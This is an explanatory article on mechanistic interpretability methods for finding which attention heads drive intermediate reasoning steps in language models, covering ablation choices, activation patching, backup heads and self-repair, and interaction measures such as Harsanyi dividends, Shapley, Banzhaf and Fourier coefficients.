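# Using interaction analysis to find the attention heads that drive intermediate reasoning steps in large language models

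## What does it mean for an attention head to drive a reasoning step?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within each position. The attention part consists of small units called attention heads, which run in parallel. Interaction analysis is the study of what these heads do individually and in combination. Researchers studying reasoning use it to find which heads cause the steps a model takes on the way to an answer, and which heads they could remove without changing those steps.

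Knowing which heads drive a reasoning step matters to anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning, because some steps never appear in the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, and could sometimes flag reasoning that the model's responses did not make clear. It also matters to people who want to edit a model, since they need to know which parts to change and what else will break. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists targeted editing as one use for locating heads, but also cites earlier work in which editing the located weights was not always the best way to change behaviour.

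### What a head computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that communicate through a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every head and MLP adds its output to it.

To produce its output at position *i*, a head first computes a query from the residual stream there, and a key and a value from the residual stream at each position up to *i*. It compares the query with every key by a dot product. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*:

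$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from *i* to *j*, $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves.

Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs, which are added together. The heads can still interact because later layers process the sum through softmaxes and MLPs, which are not linear, so their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, one head's output may change nothing unless a second head adds its own.

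There are a lot of them. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use as a test animal, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32, or 1,024, and the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers of 128, or 16,128. (In the Llama models several heads share one set of keys and values. Each still has its own queries and its own output, so experimenters can remove or replace them one at a time, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does.)

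### Written and unwritten steps

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The natural way to reach the answer, Austin, is to first work out that the state is Texas. The model might write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, which makes this a written step. If it answers "Austin" straight away, any step through Texas is unwritten and exists only in the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally.

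Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the unwritten step is real. They found groups of features (interpretable patterns of activity) for Texas, suppressed them, and switched on the California features they had found with a matching question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This shows that the step exists and that the answer depends on it, although the same analysis also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Their method takes the attention patterns of the original run as given and does not explain them, so it leaves open which heads carry the step.

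### Drivers and bystanders

Identifying the heads that drive a reasoning step requires a measure that changes when the step changes. The value function $v(S)$ is this measure when only the heads in a set *S* are active. It could be the model's accuracy or the probability the model gives to the right token. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) turns each head on or off with a gate set to one or zero, and subtracts the model's score with every head off so that the empty set has value zero.

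For a given step, a value function $v$ that measures it, and a set of inputs, a head *h* is a **driver** of the step if $v(S \cup \{h\})$ differs from $v(S)$ by more than noise for at least one set *S* of other heads. Otherwise, it is a **bystander**.

Under this definition, a head is a driver if it makes a clear difference in at least one combination of the other heads, and a bystander only if it makes no difference in any of them. Llama-3.1-8B has $2^{1023}$ such combinations, too many to check, so in practice "bystander" means that a head made no difference in the combinations somebody tried. The definition is also broad if taken literally. With nearly all heads off, a model produces nonsense, and a head that slightly changes a token's probability within that nonsense has little to do with reasoning. The combinations that matter are the ones that leave the model mostly working.

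Which heads count as driving a step depends on the value function. For a written step, it can be the probability of "Texas" at the place where the model writes it. An unwritten step has no such token. The probability of the final answer is an easy substitute, but it also depends on everything else the answer needs. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the features for "capital" kept the model from answering "Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. If the value function measured only the probability of "Austin", a head that handles the word "capital" would wrongly count as driving the step through Texas.

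*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), a study of two-step questions in several languages, compares three prompts for each chain of facts. One chain links the tennis player Rod Laver to his country, Australia, and then to its capital, Canberra. The first prompt asks only for the middle term (Australia), the second asks for the final answer without naming the middle term, and the third gives the middle term and asks for the final answer. A head that drives the intermediate step should contribute to the answers to the first two prompts but not the third.

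The definition must also specify the inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that activation patching results support claims only about the prompts tested. A head might drive the step from Dallas to Texas but play no part in the step from 17 × 3 to 51.

### Why it is not enough to look at a head

The easiest evidence to get about a head is its attention pattern, and early work often treated that pattern as an explanation of the model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how this approach lost credibility around 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions. In the equation above, the weight $A_{ij}$ is only one factor in the output. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the vector at position *j* into something close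 to zero, or something that no later component uses, even a weight of 0.9 on that position has little or no effect on the model's output. Heavy attention to the first token of a text is also common, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes, whether or not that token is relevant to the question.

A second kind of indirect evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a fact, such as the name of the state, from a head's output or from the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on into those the model also relies on and those that only the probe uses. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only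 or random features. Removing the probe-only features disturbed the probe's readout but did not change the model's behaviour.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran into the same gap on something very like an intermediate step. In problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to add or subtract before it multiplies, and a probe could easily tell from the residual stream which of the two operations the problem called for. Quirke then added the direction that separates the two operations to the residual stream while the model was answering, to push it from one operation to the other. It gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. (In one of the two directions the push hardly disturbed the output at all, so that half of the result is weaker. And the test rules out a large effect of this one direction,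 at the layer where Quirke added it, and no more.)

### Removing a head and swapping its output

Causal evidence requires an intervention. Ablation removes a head's contribution to the residual stream by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with the zero vector, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with the head's output on another input.

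The choice between zero and mean ablation can change whether a head counts as a driver. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that appear when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the question, later layers may have come to depend on that constant. Zeroing the head could then do damage even though the head carries no information about the question, so zero ablation would count it as a driver and mean ablation would not. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation, because the mean ablations it tried in preliminary runs barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal.

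*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not a specially neutral value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the head's information about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm done when the replacement feeds later layers something false or incoherent. To estimate how much is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. That constant holds no information about the input either, so any extra damage from the usual methods must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives a gift. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of what the standard methods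 measure as importance on that task is therefore an artefact of the replacement.

A coding error can also make an ablation remove the wrong values. Software usually joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

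Activation patching goes beyond removing a head by testing whether copying its output from one run into another also transfers the behaviour. For the Dallas question, we run the model on the Oakland version and save the output of one head. We then run the model on the Dallas version, replacing that head's output with the saved one and leaving everything else alone, and measure how far the model's prediction moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".

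The direction of copying determines what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (also called resample ablation), which tests whether the original output was necessary for the behaviour, from copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, which tests whether the clean output is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) therefore follows its patching with zero ablation, because heads that can shift a model towards step-by-step behaviour may still be unnecessary for it.

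Patching can also mislead without the right comparison. In problems about clock times, Quirke copied the output of one important head in Qwen from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. Copying the head's output from a different subtraction prompt raised that log-probability by 1.34, so the head was carrying some general context of the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

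### The single-head effect, and what it leaves open

The most common test in this field is the single-head effect, which is the change in the value function *v* when one head *h* is removed and all the others are kept. It equals $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{h\})$, where *N* is the set of all heads. Bair and colleagues use accuracy for *v* and remove heads by zero ablation. They tested mathematics and other target tasks in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and found that zeroing as few as five heads could cut performance on a target task by up to 60% while mostly sparing unrelated tasks.

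Accuracy is a coarse measure of a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% on Huang's arithmetic problems, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where ablating a head could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers. The log-probability of the right token changed in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer a continuous measure, the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. On word problems, accuracy counts only final answers, so a drop doesn't show which step went wrong.

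Even with a finer value function, a larger gap would remain, because the single-head effect covers only one of the $2^{1023}$ combinations of the other heads in which a head might matter. Bair and colleagues switch off many heads at once to speed up their search, but they assume that the effects of separate heads roughly add up, and they treat whatever does not fit as noise. Interaction analysis starts from that remainder.

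One use of interaction analysis is to find driving heads that single-head tests miss. If other heads compensate for a removed head within the same run (self-repair), removing that head alone may have almost no effect, even though the step depends on it when the model is intact. Only a test that removes several heads together could reveal this dependence.

The other is to rule out heads that only look important. Some look important because of their attention patterns or because a probe can read the state from them. If a thorough search over combinations found no effect for such a head, that would be good evidence that it is a bystander. Other heads look important because they have a large single-head effect. By the definition above, these already drive whatever *v* measures, and testing more combinations won't change that. They could still be bystanders to the *step* if the damage came from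 spoofing or from another part of the task. An interaction measure that uses the same ablation and value function will have both problems, so ruling out these heads requires a better replacement or a value function closer to the step.

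## Why can removing heads one at a time mislead?

A toy transformer from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with just two heads, A and B. Their outputs add up and then pass through a nonlinear function. Depending on that function, either head is enough to produce the output (OR), both are needed (AND), or their contributions simply add (ADDER). The table gives the output for each combination of working heads, and then the drops an experimenter would measure.

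| Arrangement | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Drop from removing A | Drop from removing B | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the OR row, either head is enough on its own, so removing just one changes nothing. Removing heads one at a time would therefore show zero effect for both and wrongly suggest that neither drives the result, even though each head determines the result when the other is off.

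In the AND row, each head gets credit for the entire output, and the single drops sum to 2 when there was only 1 to lose. That overstates each head's share but doesn't hide a driver. Only in the ADDER row do the single drops sum to the joint drop, as Bair and colleagues assume. (A gap between the two is the simplest sign of an interaction, and formal interaction indices build on it.)

### The indirect-object task

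The best-known real case comes from a sentence-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit (its raw score before the softmax) was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The task involves little reasoning, but it has a kind of unwritten intermediate step, because the model has to detect that John occurs twice before it can pick Mary.

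The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal less directly. An induction head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it relies on a previous-token head having copied information about the first "John" to the next position. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

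There are three name-movers, and a few heads that make the right name less likely. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name-movers, other heads began to copy the name instead. These backup name-movers do little copying in the intact model. They are the standard example of self-repair, and a real-model case that roughly matches the OR row of the table.

The 2022 circuit is now mostly of historical interest and used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, still uses the task. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests of completeness.

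*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a different problem, caused by removing many components at once. Circuits are usually tested by replacing everything outside them with averages. The paper applies this test to sentences with an extra clause, "Mary was happy", in the middle. Both names now occur twice, so a circuit that works by discarding the repeated name should fail. GPT-2 small still scored Mary above the other name by 2.118, and the isolated circuit did so by 2.722. With a third mention of Mary, the full model's margin fell to 1.227, while the circuit's rose to 3.174.

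The test itself caused this. Its averaging cut off the duplicate-token and induction heads from every name except the second "John", so the isolated circuit could suppress only John, a restriction the full model doesn't have. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new sentences, they recovered every head of the old circuit, with some extra connections. The list of heads has held up better than the simple account of what they compute.

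### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how misleading single removals are for the name-movers and their backups. On their version of the task, GPT-2 small's margin between the right and wrong names was 2.57. Removing the three name-movers one at a time reduced the margin by a total of 0.30, and removing them together reduced it by 0.28. For the eight backups, the single drops summed to 0.37 and the joint drop was 0.30. For all eleven heads, the single drops summed to 0.67, but the joint drop was 1.30, about half the margin. For random sets of the same size, the joint drop was roughly equal to the sum of the single drops.

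The joint drop from removing the three name-movers matches the sum of their single drops, so an experimenter who tested only those three, even as a group, would see no interaction and conclude that the heads matter little. Testing heads in groups helps only if the group includes the heads that compensate when others are removed.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each set of heads contributed directly to the margin. When the name-movers were removed, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the 133 heads in neither group rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the eight backups account for only part of the repair. Some of the rest could come from the heads that normally push against the right name, which are among the 133.

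To find backups without knowing them in advance, their method starts from a set of primary heads, here the three name-movers, and compares each other head's effect before and after their removal:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Remove all the primary heads together and record the new logits as a second baseline.
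4. With the primary heads still out, remove each candidate as well and record the change from the second baseline.
5. Score each candidate by how much larger its effect is in step 4 than in step 2.

In symbols, for a candidate *u* and a primary set *S*,

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

where $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the heads in *M*. The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that raises every logit equally counts for nothing, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction also cancels the importance a head already had. What remains reflects the combined interactions, of every order, between the candidate and the primary set.

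Gong and colleagues then checked the ranking against the eight known backups. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Ranking by single removal scored 0.603 and put none of the backups in its top twenty. Ranking by step 4 alone scored only 0.758, because it also favours heads that matter all the time. The full method scored 0.941, with four of the eight backups in its top eight and about six in its top twenty.

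The backups show up only after the removal of the particular heads they back up, and removing other heads that do similar damage doesn't expose them. To test this, 5,000 random triples of heads were searched for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Starting from those triples, the method scored about 0.40, worse than guessing.

They also tested whether the top eight heads compensate for the loss of the name-movers. After removing the name-movers, they froze these eight heads at their normal outputs so that the heads could not respond. This reduced the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups instead reduced it by 0.57, so the four unfamiliar heads in the top eight may well do some of the compensating.

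Better measurement of single heads in the intact model would not necessarily solve the problem. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example, in which the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a\,]\,w$$

Here *q* is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed, *a* is the backup's activation, and *w* is the push towards the right answer. While *q* = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *a* is, so removing the backup changes nothing. The gradient with respect to *a* is also zero, so gradient shortcuts miss the backup too. A head with the same activation that doesn't appear in the formula would give identical measurements. When *q* = 0, the push depends entirely on the backup. Real backups usually have some measurable effect even when the primary heads are present.

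The method is hard to apply to reasoning because it needs a primary set to start from, and for most reasoning steps nobody has one. Its results are also much weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. On a copying task in eight other models, removing the sets it picked always did more damage than removing random sets, but it beat plain single-head ranking in only five of the eight.

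### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Conditional Co-Ablation removes extra heads to expose an OR arrangement. Chen and colleagues detect it with activation patching, by comparing the effects of copying activations in each direction between two runs.

Corrupting a clean run starts from the "both" column of the table and disables one head. In the AND row, disabling either head lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the test finds both heads. In the OR row, the output stays at 1, so the test finds neither. Restoring a corrupted run starts from the "neither" column and brings back one head. Bringing back either head raises the OR output from 0 to 1, but the AND output stays at 0 because the other head is still missing. The ADDER output changes in both tests.

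Together, the two tests can therefore sort connections by gate type. A connection belongs to an AND gate if it matters only when corrupted, to an OR gate if it matters only when restored, and to an ADDER if it matters in both cases. The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a search through combinations.

Redundancy also explains why circuit searches can return different circuits on different runs. Most searches corrupt a clean run, and many test connections one at a time and remove those that make no difference. When two connections form an OR pair, meaning either one is enough, such a search removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, because removing both would change the output.

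Chen and colleagues applied the sorting to connections between components in GPT-2 small, including on the indirect-object task. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. If reasoning circuits are built the same way, removing heads one at a time would reveal the links between successive steps fairly well but miss heads that duplicate each other within a step. However, results from one grammatical task are not enough to assume that reasoning circuits share this structure.

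This sorting can still miss heads. Suppose three heads feed a component and any two of them are enough. Disabling one has no effect because the other two remain, and restoring one to a corrupted run has no effect because the other two are still missing. Both tests would miss all three heads. The labels also depend on the cut-off the experimenter chooses for each test. Chen and colleagues keep the same number of connections from each test, because a mismatch would mislabel ADDER connections as AND or OR.

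### Groups of heads in a copying task

Larger groups can show both patterns at once. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; a different Wang from the one behind the 2022 circuit) used only the weights to estimate how strongly each head's output feeds into each later head. Grouping GPT-2 small's heads by these links produced a community of 30 heads, including all five of the model's main induction heads. Wang then replaced heads' outputs with their averages and measured copying on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The measure was how much better the model predicted the repeat than the first 128 tokens.

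Removing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of this advantage. Removing the previous-token head destroyed 1.9%, and removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%. The 13.5% is hardly distinguishable from chance, since removing one random set of matching heads destroyed 36.1%. Removing all 25 heads outside the main five together destroyed 72.9%, so the previous-token head and some of the other 24 evidently substitute for each other, as in the OR row. That is why the separate removals make these 25 heads look nearly dispensable.

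The five induction heads relate to those 25 in the opposite way. Removing the two groups separately destroyed 60.8% and 72.9%, which sum to well over 100%, while removing all 30 heads destroyed 94.7%. That is closer to the AND row, which makes sense if the induction heads depend on the output of the other 25. (Random sets matched to the whole community destroyed a median of 1.9%, so the damage is specific to the community.) Whether the community looks redundant or interdependent depends on how the experimenter divides it.

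In larger models, even the five main heads can look unimportant. Removing them together reduced the copying advantage by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In GPT-2 medium, removing the other 42 heads of the corresponding community reduced it by 75.4%. The comparison is less clear in GPT-2 large, where the community has 184 heads and removing random sets of that size already reduced the advantage by 20 to 24%. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets reduced it by 64 to 97%, and Wang treats that result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

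### What single-head scores are still good for

Single-head scores can still be useful. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) used them in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* to decide which weights to delete from a model so that it takes fewer resources to run. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning, zeroes one head's output at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the target text on a few hundred reasoning problems. It converts each head's score into a factor between 1 and 10, multiplies the size of every weight in the head by that factor, and deletes the weights with the smallest products. For MLP weights, it uses the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

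The problems came from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). Sheth and colleagues compared their method with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Causal Attribution Pruning first and Wanda second:

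| Weights deleted | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 71.5% / 59.5% | 65.5% / 65.0% | 74.2% / 68.7% |
| 20% | 65.4% / 72.1% | 63.1% / 60.5% | 70.8% / 43.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% / 1.7% | 6.9% / 51.7% | 30.1% / 8.5% |

On Llama, the head scores seem to help when 10 or 20% of weights are deleted, especially on ARC-Challenge, although Wanda did better on GSM8K at 20%. At 50%, the model's performance largely collapsed under the new method, which Sheth and colleagues attribute to its crude treatment of MLP weights. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other at 10 and 20%, and the new method scored higher at 50%. The benchmark results seem noisy, because Wanda's GSM8K accuracy on Llama rose by 12.6 points when it deleted twice as many weights. The new method's 12-point lead on that benchmark at 10% may therefore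 not mean much.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the head scores. If every head had the same factor, the method would just delete the smallest weights, and Sheth and colleagues did not compare their results with that simpler version. Shuffling the scores among the heads would be another good check.

If the scores do help, that would support keeping heads with large single-head effects, but it would not show that the low-scoring heads are irrelevant. When pruning protects a primary head, its backup never has to compensate, so damaging the backup would not hurt performance. Pruning would therefore work equally well whether the low-scoring heads were backups or irrelevant. The method also trims only those heads' smallest weights instead of removing the heads.

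When Sheth and colleagues used the same scores to remove whole heads, accuracy fell sharply once they had mistakenly removed a few important ones. Pairs of heads that back each other up could cause this, because both would score low and be removed, but the experiment doesn't separate that explanation from ordinary errors in the scores. It also doesn't measure reasoning steps, since Sheth and colleagues graded only the final answer.

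## How is an interaction between heads defined and measured?

The simplest measure of an interaction compares four runs of the model. For heads *i* and *j*, with some set *T* of other heads switched on, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

or, in words, the value with both heads, minus the value with only the first, minus the value with only the second, plus the value with neither. If the heads contribute independently, switching on *j* adds the same amount whether or not *i* is on, and the result is zero. A positive result means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. The toy arrangements in the previous section give +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. When *T* contains all the other heads, $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the sum of the two single drops minus the joint drop.

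The same two heads can be synergistic for one choice of *T*, the set of other heads left on, and redundant for another. The measures below differ mainly in how they handle this dependence on *T*.

### A reader and its backup

Suppose that head *r* can push the model towards the right answer only if it receives a message, and that either head *a* or its backup *b* can supply the message. Head *c* does nothing. In the Dallas question, *a* and *b* might both supply "Texas", and *r* might use it to find "Austin". If each letter is 1 when its head is on and 0 when it is off, the value function is

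$$v = ra + rb - rab$$

This equals 1 when *r* is on together with *a*, *b* or both, and 0 otherwise. The last term stops the formula from counting the message twice.

Removing *r* from the full model lowers the score by 1. Removing *a*, *b* or *c* alone leaves it unchanged, so single removals don't distinguish the two suppliers from the head that does nothing.

The pairwise measure does better, but its results depend on which other heads are on. It is −1 for *a* and *b* when *r* is on, and 0 when *r* is off. It is +1 for *r* and *a* when *b* is off, and 0 when *b* is on. Testing pairs in the otherwise intact model would therefore show that *a* and *b* back each other up, but not that *r* depends on *a*. Testing them with every other head off would show that *r* depends on *a*, but not that *a* and *b* back each other up.

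### Dividends

The Möbius coefficient, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, gives each set of heads one number that does not depend on a choice of *T*:

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

Here |*T*| is the number of heads in *T*. The dividend is what remains of a set's value after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets. For a pair, it equals the pairwise measure with every other head off. Adding up the dividends of every subset of *S* gives back *v*(*S*), so the dividends contain all the information in the value function.

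In the example, {*r*,*a*} and {*r*,*b*} each have a dividend of 1, {*r*,*a*,*b*} has −1, and every other set has 0. The −1 is needed because the dividends of the two pairs add up to 2, but the actual value with all three heads on is 1.

The pair {*a*,*b*} has a dividend of zero even though the two heads back each other up. With *r* off, neither head can affect the output, so their redundancy appears only in the dividend of the triple. In a real model, backups may need many other heads to be on before they can affect the output, so the redundancy could appear in the dividends of much larger sets. Dividends of small sets also describe a model with nearly every head off. Experimenters can avoid that by analysing a few heads and leaving the rest of the model on.

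A dividend is only as informative as the value function used to compute it. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes dividends for heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 school mathematics problems. It defines the value of a set of heads as the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most, which measures how much their attention varies between problems. Computing this value involves no ablation, so these dividends cannot show which heads have a causal effect. The numbers also look like an artefact of the sample size, because nearly every pair in BERT's first layer scores 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. Any two heads would get that score if each one's attention pattern were different on every problem.

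### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Four heads already have 16 dividends, so researchers often want a single number per head. The Shapley value comes from switching the heads on one at a time in random order and averaging how much the value rises when a given head's turn comes. Equivalently, it splits each dividend equally among the members of the set:

$$\phi_h = \sum_{T \ni h} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The Shapley value of *r* is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and that of *a* is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The values of all the heads add up to the difference between the full model and the model with every head off. *Shapley Head Pruning* applied Shapley values to attention heads.

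A head's Banzhaf value is the average change from switching it on, weighting every combination of the other heads equally. Head *r* makes a difference when at least one supplier is on, which happens in 3/4 of the combinations. Head *a* makes a difference only when *r* is on and *b* is off, which happens in 1/4 of them.

| Head | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
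| *r* | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| *a* | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| *b* | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values both separate the suppliers from *c*, which removing one head at a time cannot do. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total (here they sum to 1.25), but they are easy to estimate from random combinations of heads. The Shapley value gives every set size equal weight, so combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the heads on count for more than they do in the Banzhaf value.

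### When a head is a bystander

Switching on head *h* when the heads in a set *S* are already on changes the value by the sum of the dividends of every set that contains *h* and otherwise only members of *S*. If the dividend of every set containing *h* is zero, *h* makes no difference, whichever other heads are on. The reverse also holds, because each of those dividends is calculated by adding and subtracting the changes that *h* causes. So, leaving noise aside, a bystander is a head for which all of those dividends are zero.

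A zero single-head effect is a weaker condition, as head *a* shows, and so is a zero Shapley value. Suppose head *h* helps when *k* is on and hurts when *l* is on, so that *v* = *hk* − *hl*. Removing *h* from the full model changes nothing, and its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Yet *h* adds 1 when *k* is on and *l* is off, so relying on any of these three scores would mean missing a driver.

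This can't happen if no head ever lowers the value, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. But some heads in language models do lower it. For example, the indirect-object circuit has heads that make the correct name less likely.

### Fourier coefficients

A third way to describe the same value function is with Fourier coefficients, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, define for *n* heads or other components as

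$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ combinations. For any non-empty *T*, the coefficient is half the difference between the average value when an even number of *T*'s heads are on and the average value when an odd number are.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, derive formulas that convert these coefficients into the other measures:

- The Banzhaf value of head *h* is −2*F*({*h*}).
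- The Banzhaf interaction of a set, which for a pair is the average of $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ over every *T*, is $(-2)^{|T|}F(T)$ for the set *T*.
- The dividend of *T* is $(-2)^{|T|}$ times the sum of *F*(*S*) over every set *S* that contains *T*.
- The Shapley value of *h* is −2 times the sum of *F*(*S*)/|*S*| over the sets *S* that contain *h* and have an odd number of members.

In the example, *F*({*r*}) is −3/8, which gives the Banzhaf value of 3/4. *F*({*a*,*b*}) is −1/8, so the Banzhaf interaction of *a* and *b* is −1/2, the average of −1 with *r* on and 0 with *r* off. The redundancy between *a* and *b* therefore appears in the pair's Fourier coefficient, although the pair's dividend is zero. The Fourier description is less compact, because all eight subsets of {*r*,*a*,*b*} have non-zero coefficients, while only three dividends are non-zero.

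The main practical reason to use Fourier coefficients is that they are less sensitive to noise, which Kang and colleagues say the Möbius transform amplifies. A dividend for ten heads adds and subtracts 1,024 measurements, so if each measurement has an independent error of size σ, the dividend has an error of 32σ. A Fourier coefficient averages its measurements, so its error is smaller than σ. Requiring every dividend to be zero is therefore a good way to define a bystander but a poor way to test for one, because noise alone will make the measured dividends of large sets non-zero.

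Butler and colleagues also list a score called influence, the sum of *F*(*S*)² over all sets *S* that contain a given head. Squaring keeps helpful and harmful effects from cancelling, so influence is zero exactly when the head is a bystander. In the example where *h* both helps and hurts, its influence is 1/8. Influence does not show what kind of contribution a head makes or which other heads it depends on.

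### Where one number per pair fails

Many methods summarise each pair of heads with one signed number, usually an average of $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ over different sets *T*. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) defines interaction indices in general as weighted averages of this kind. The Banzhaf interaction weights every *T* equally, while the Shapley interaction index bases its weights on random orderings.

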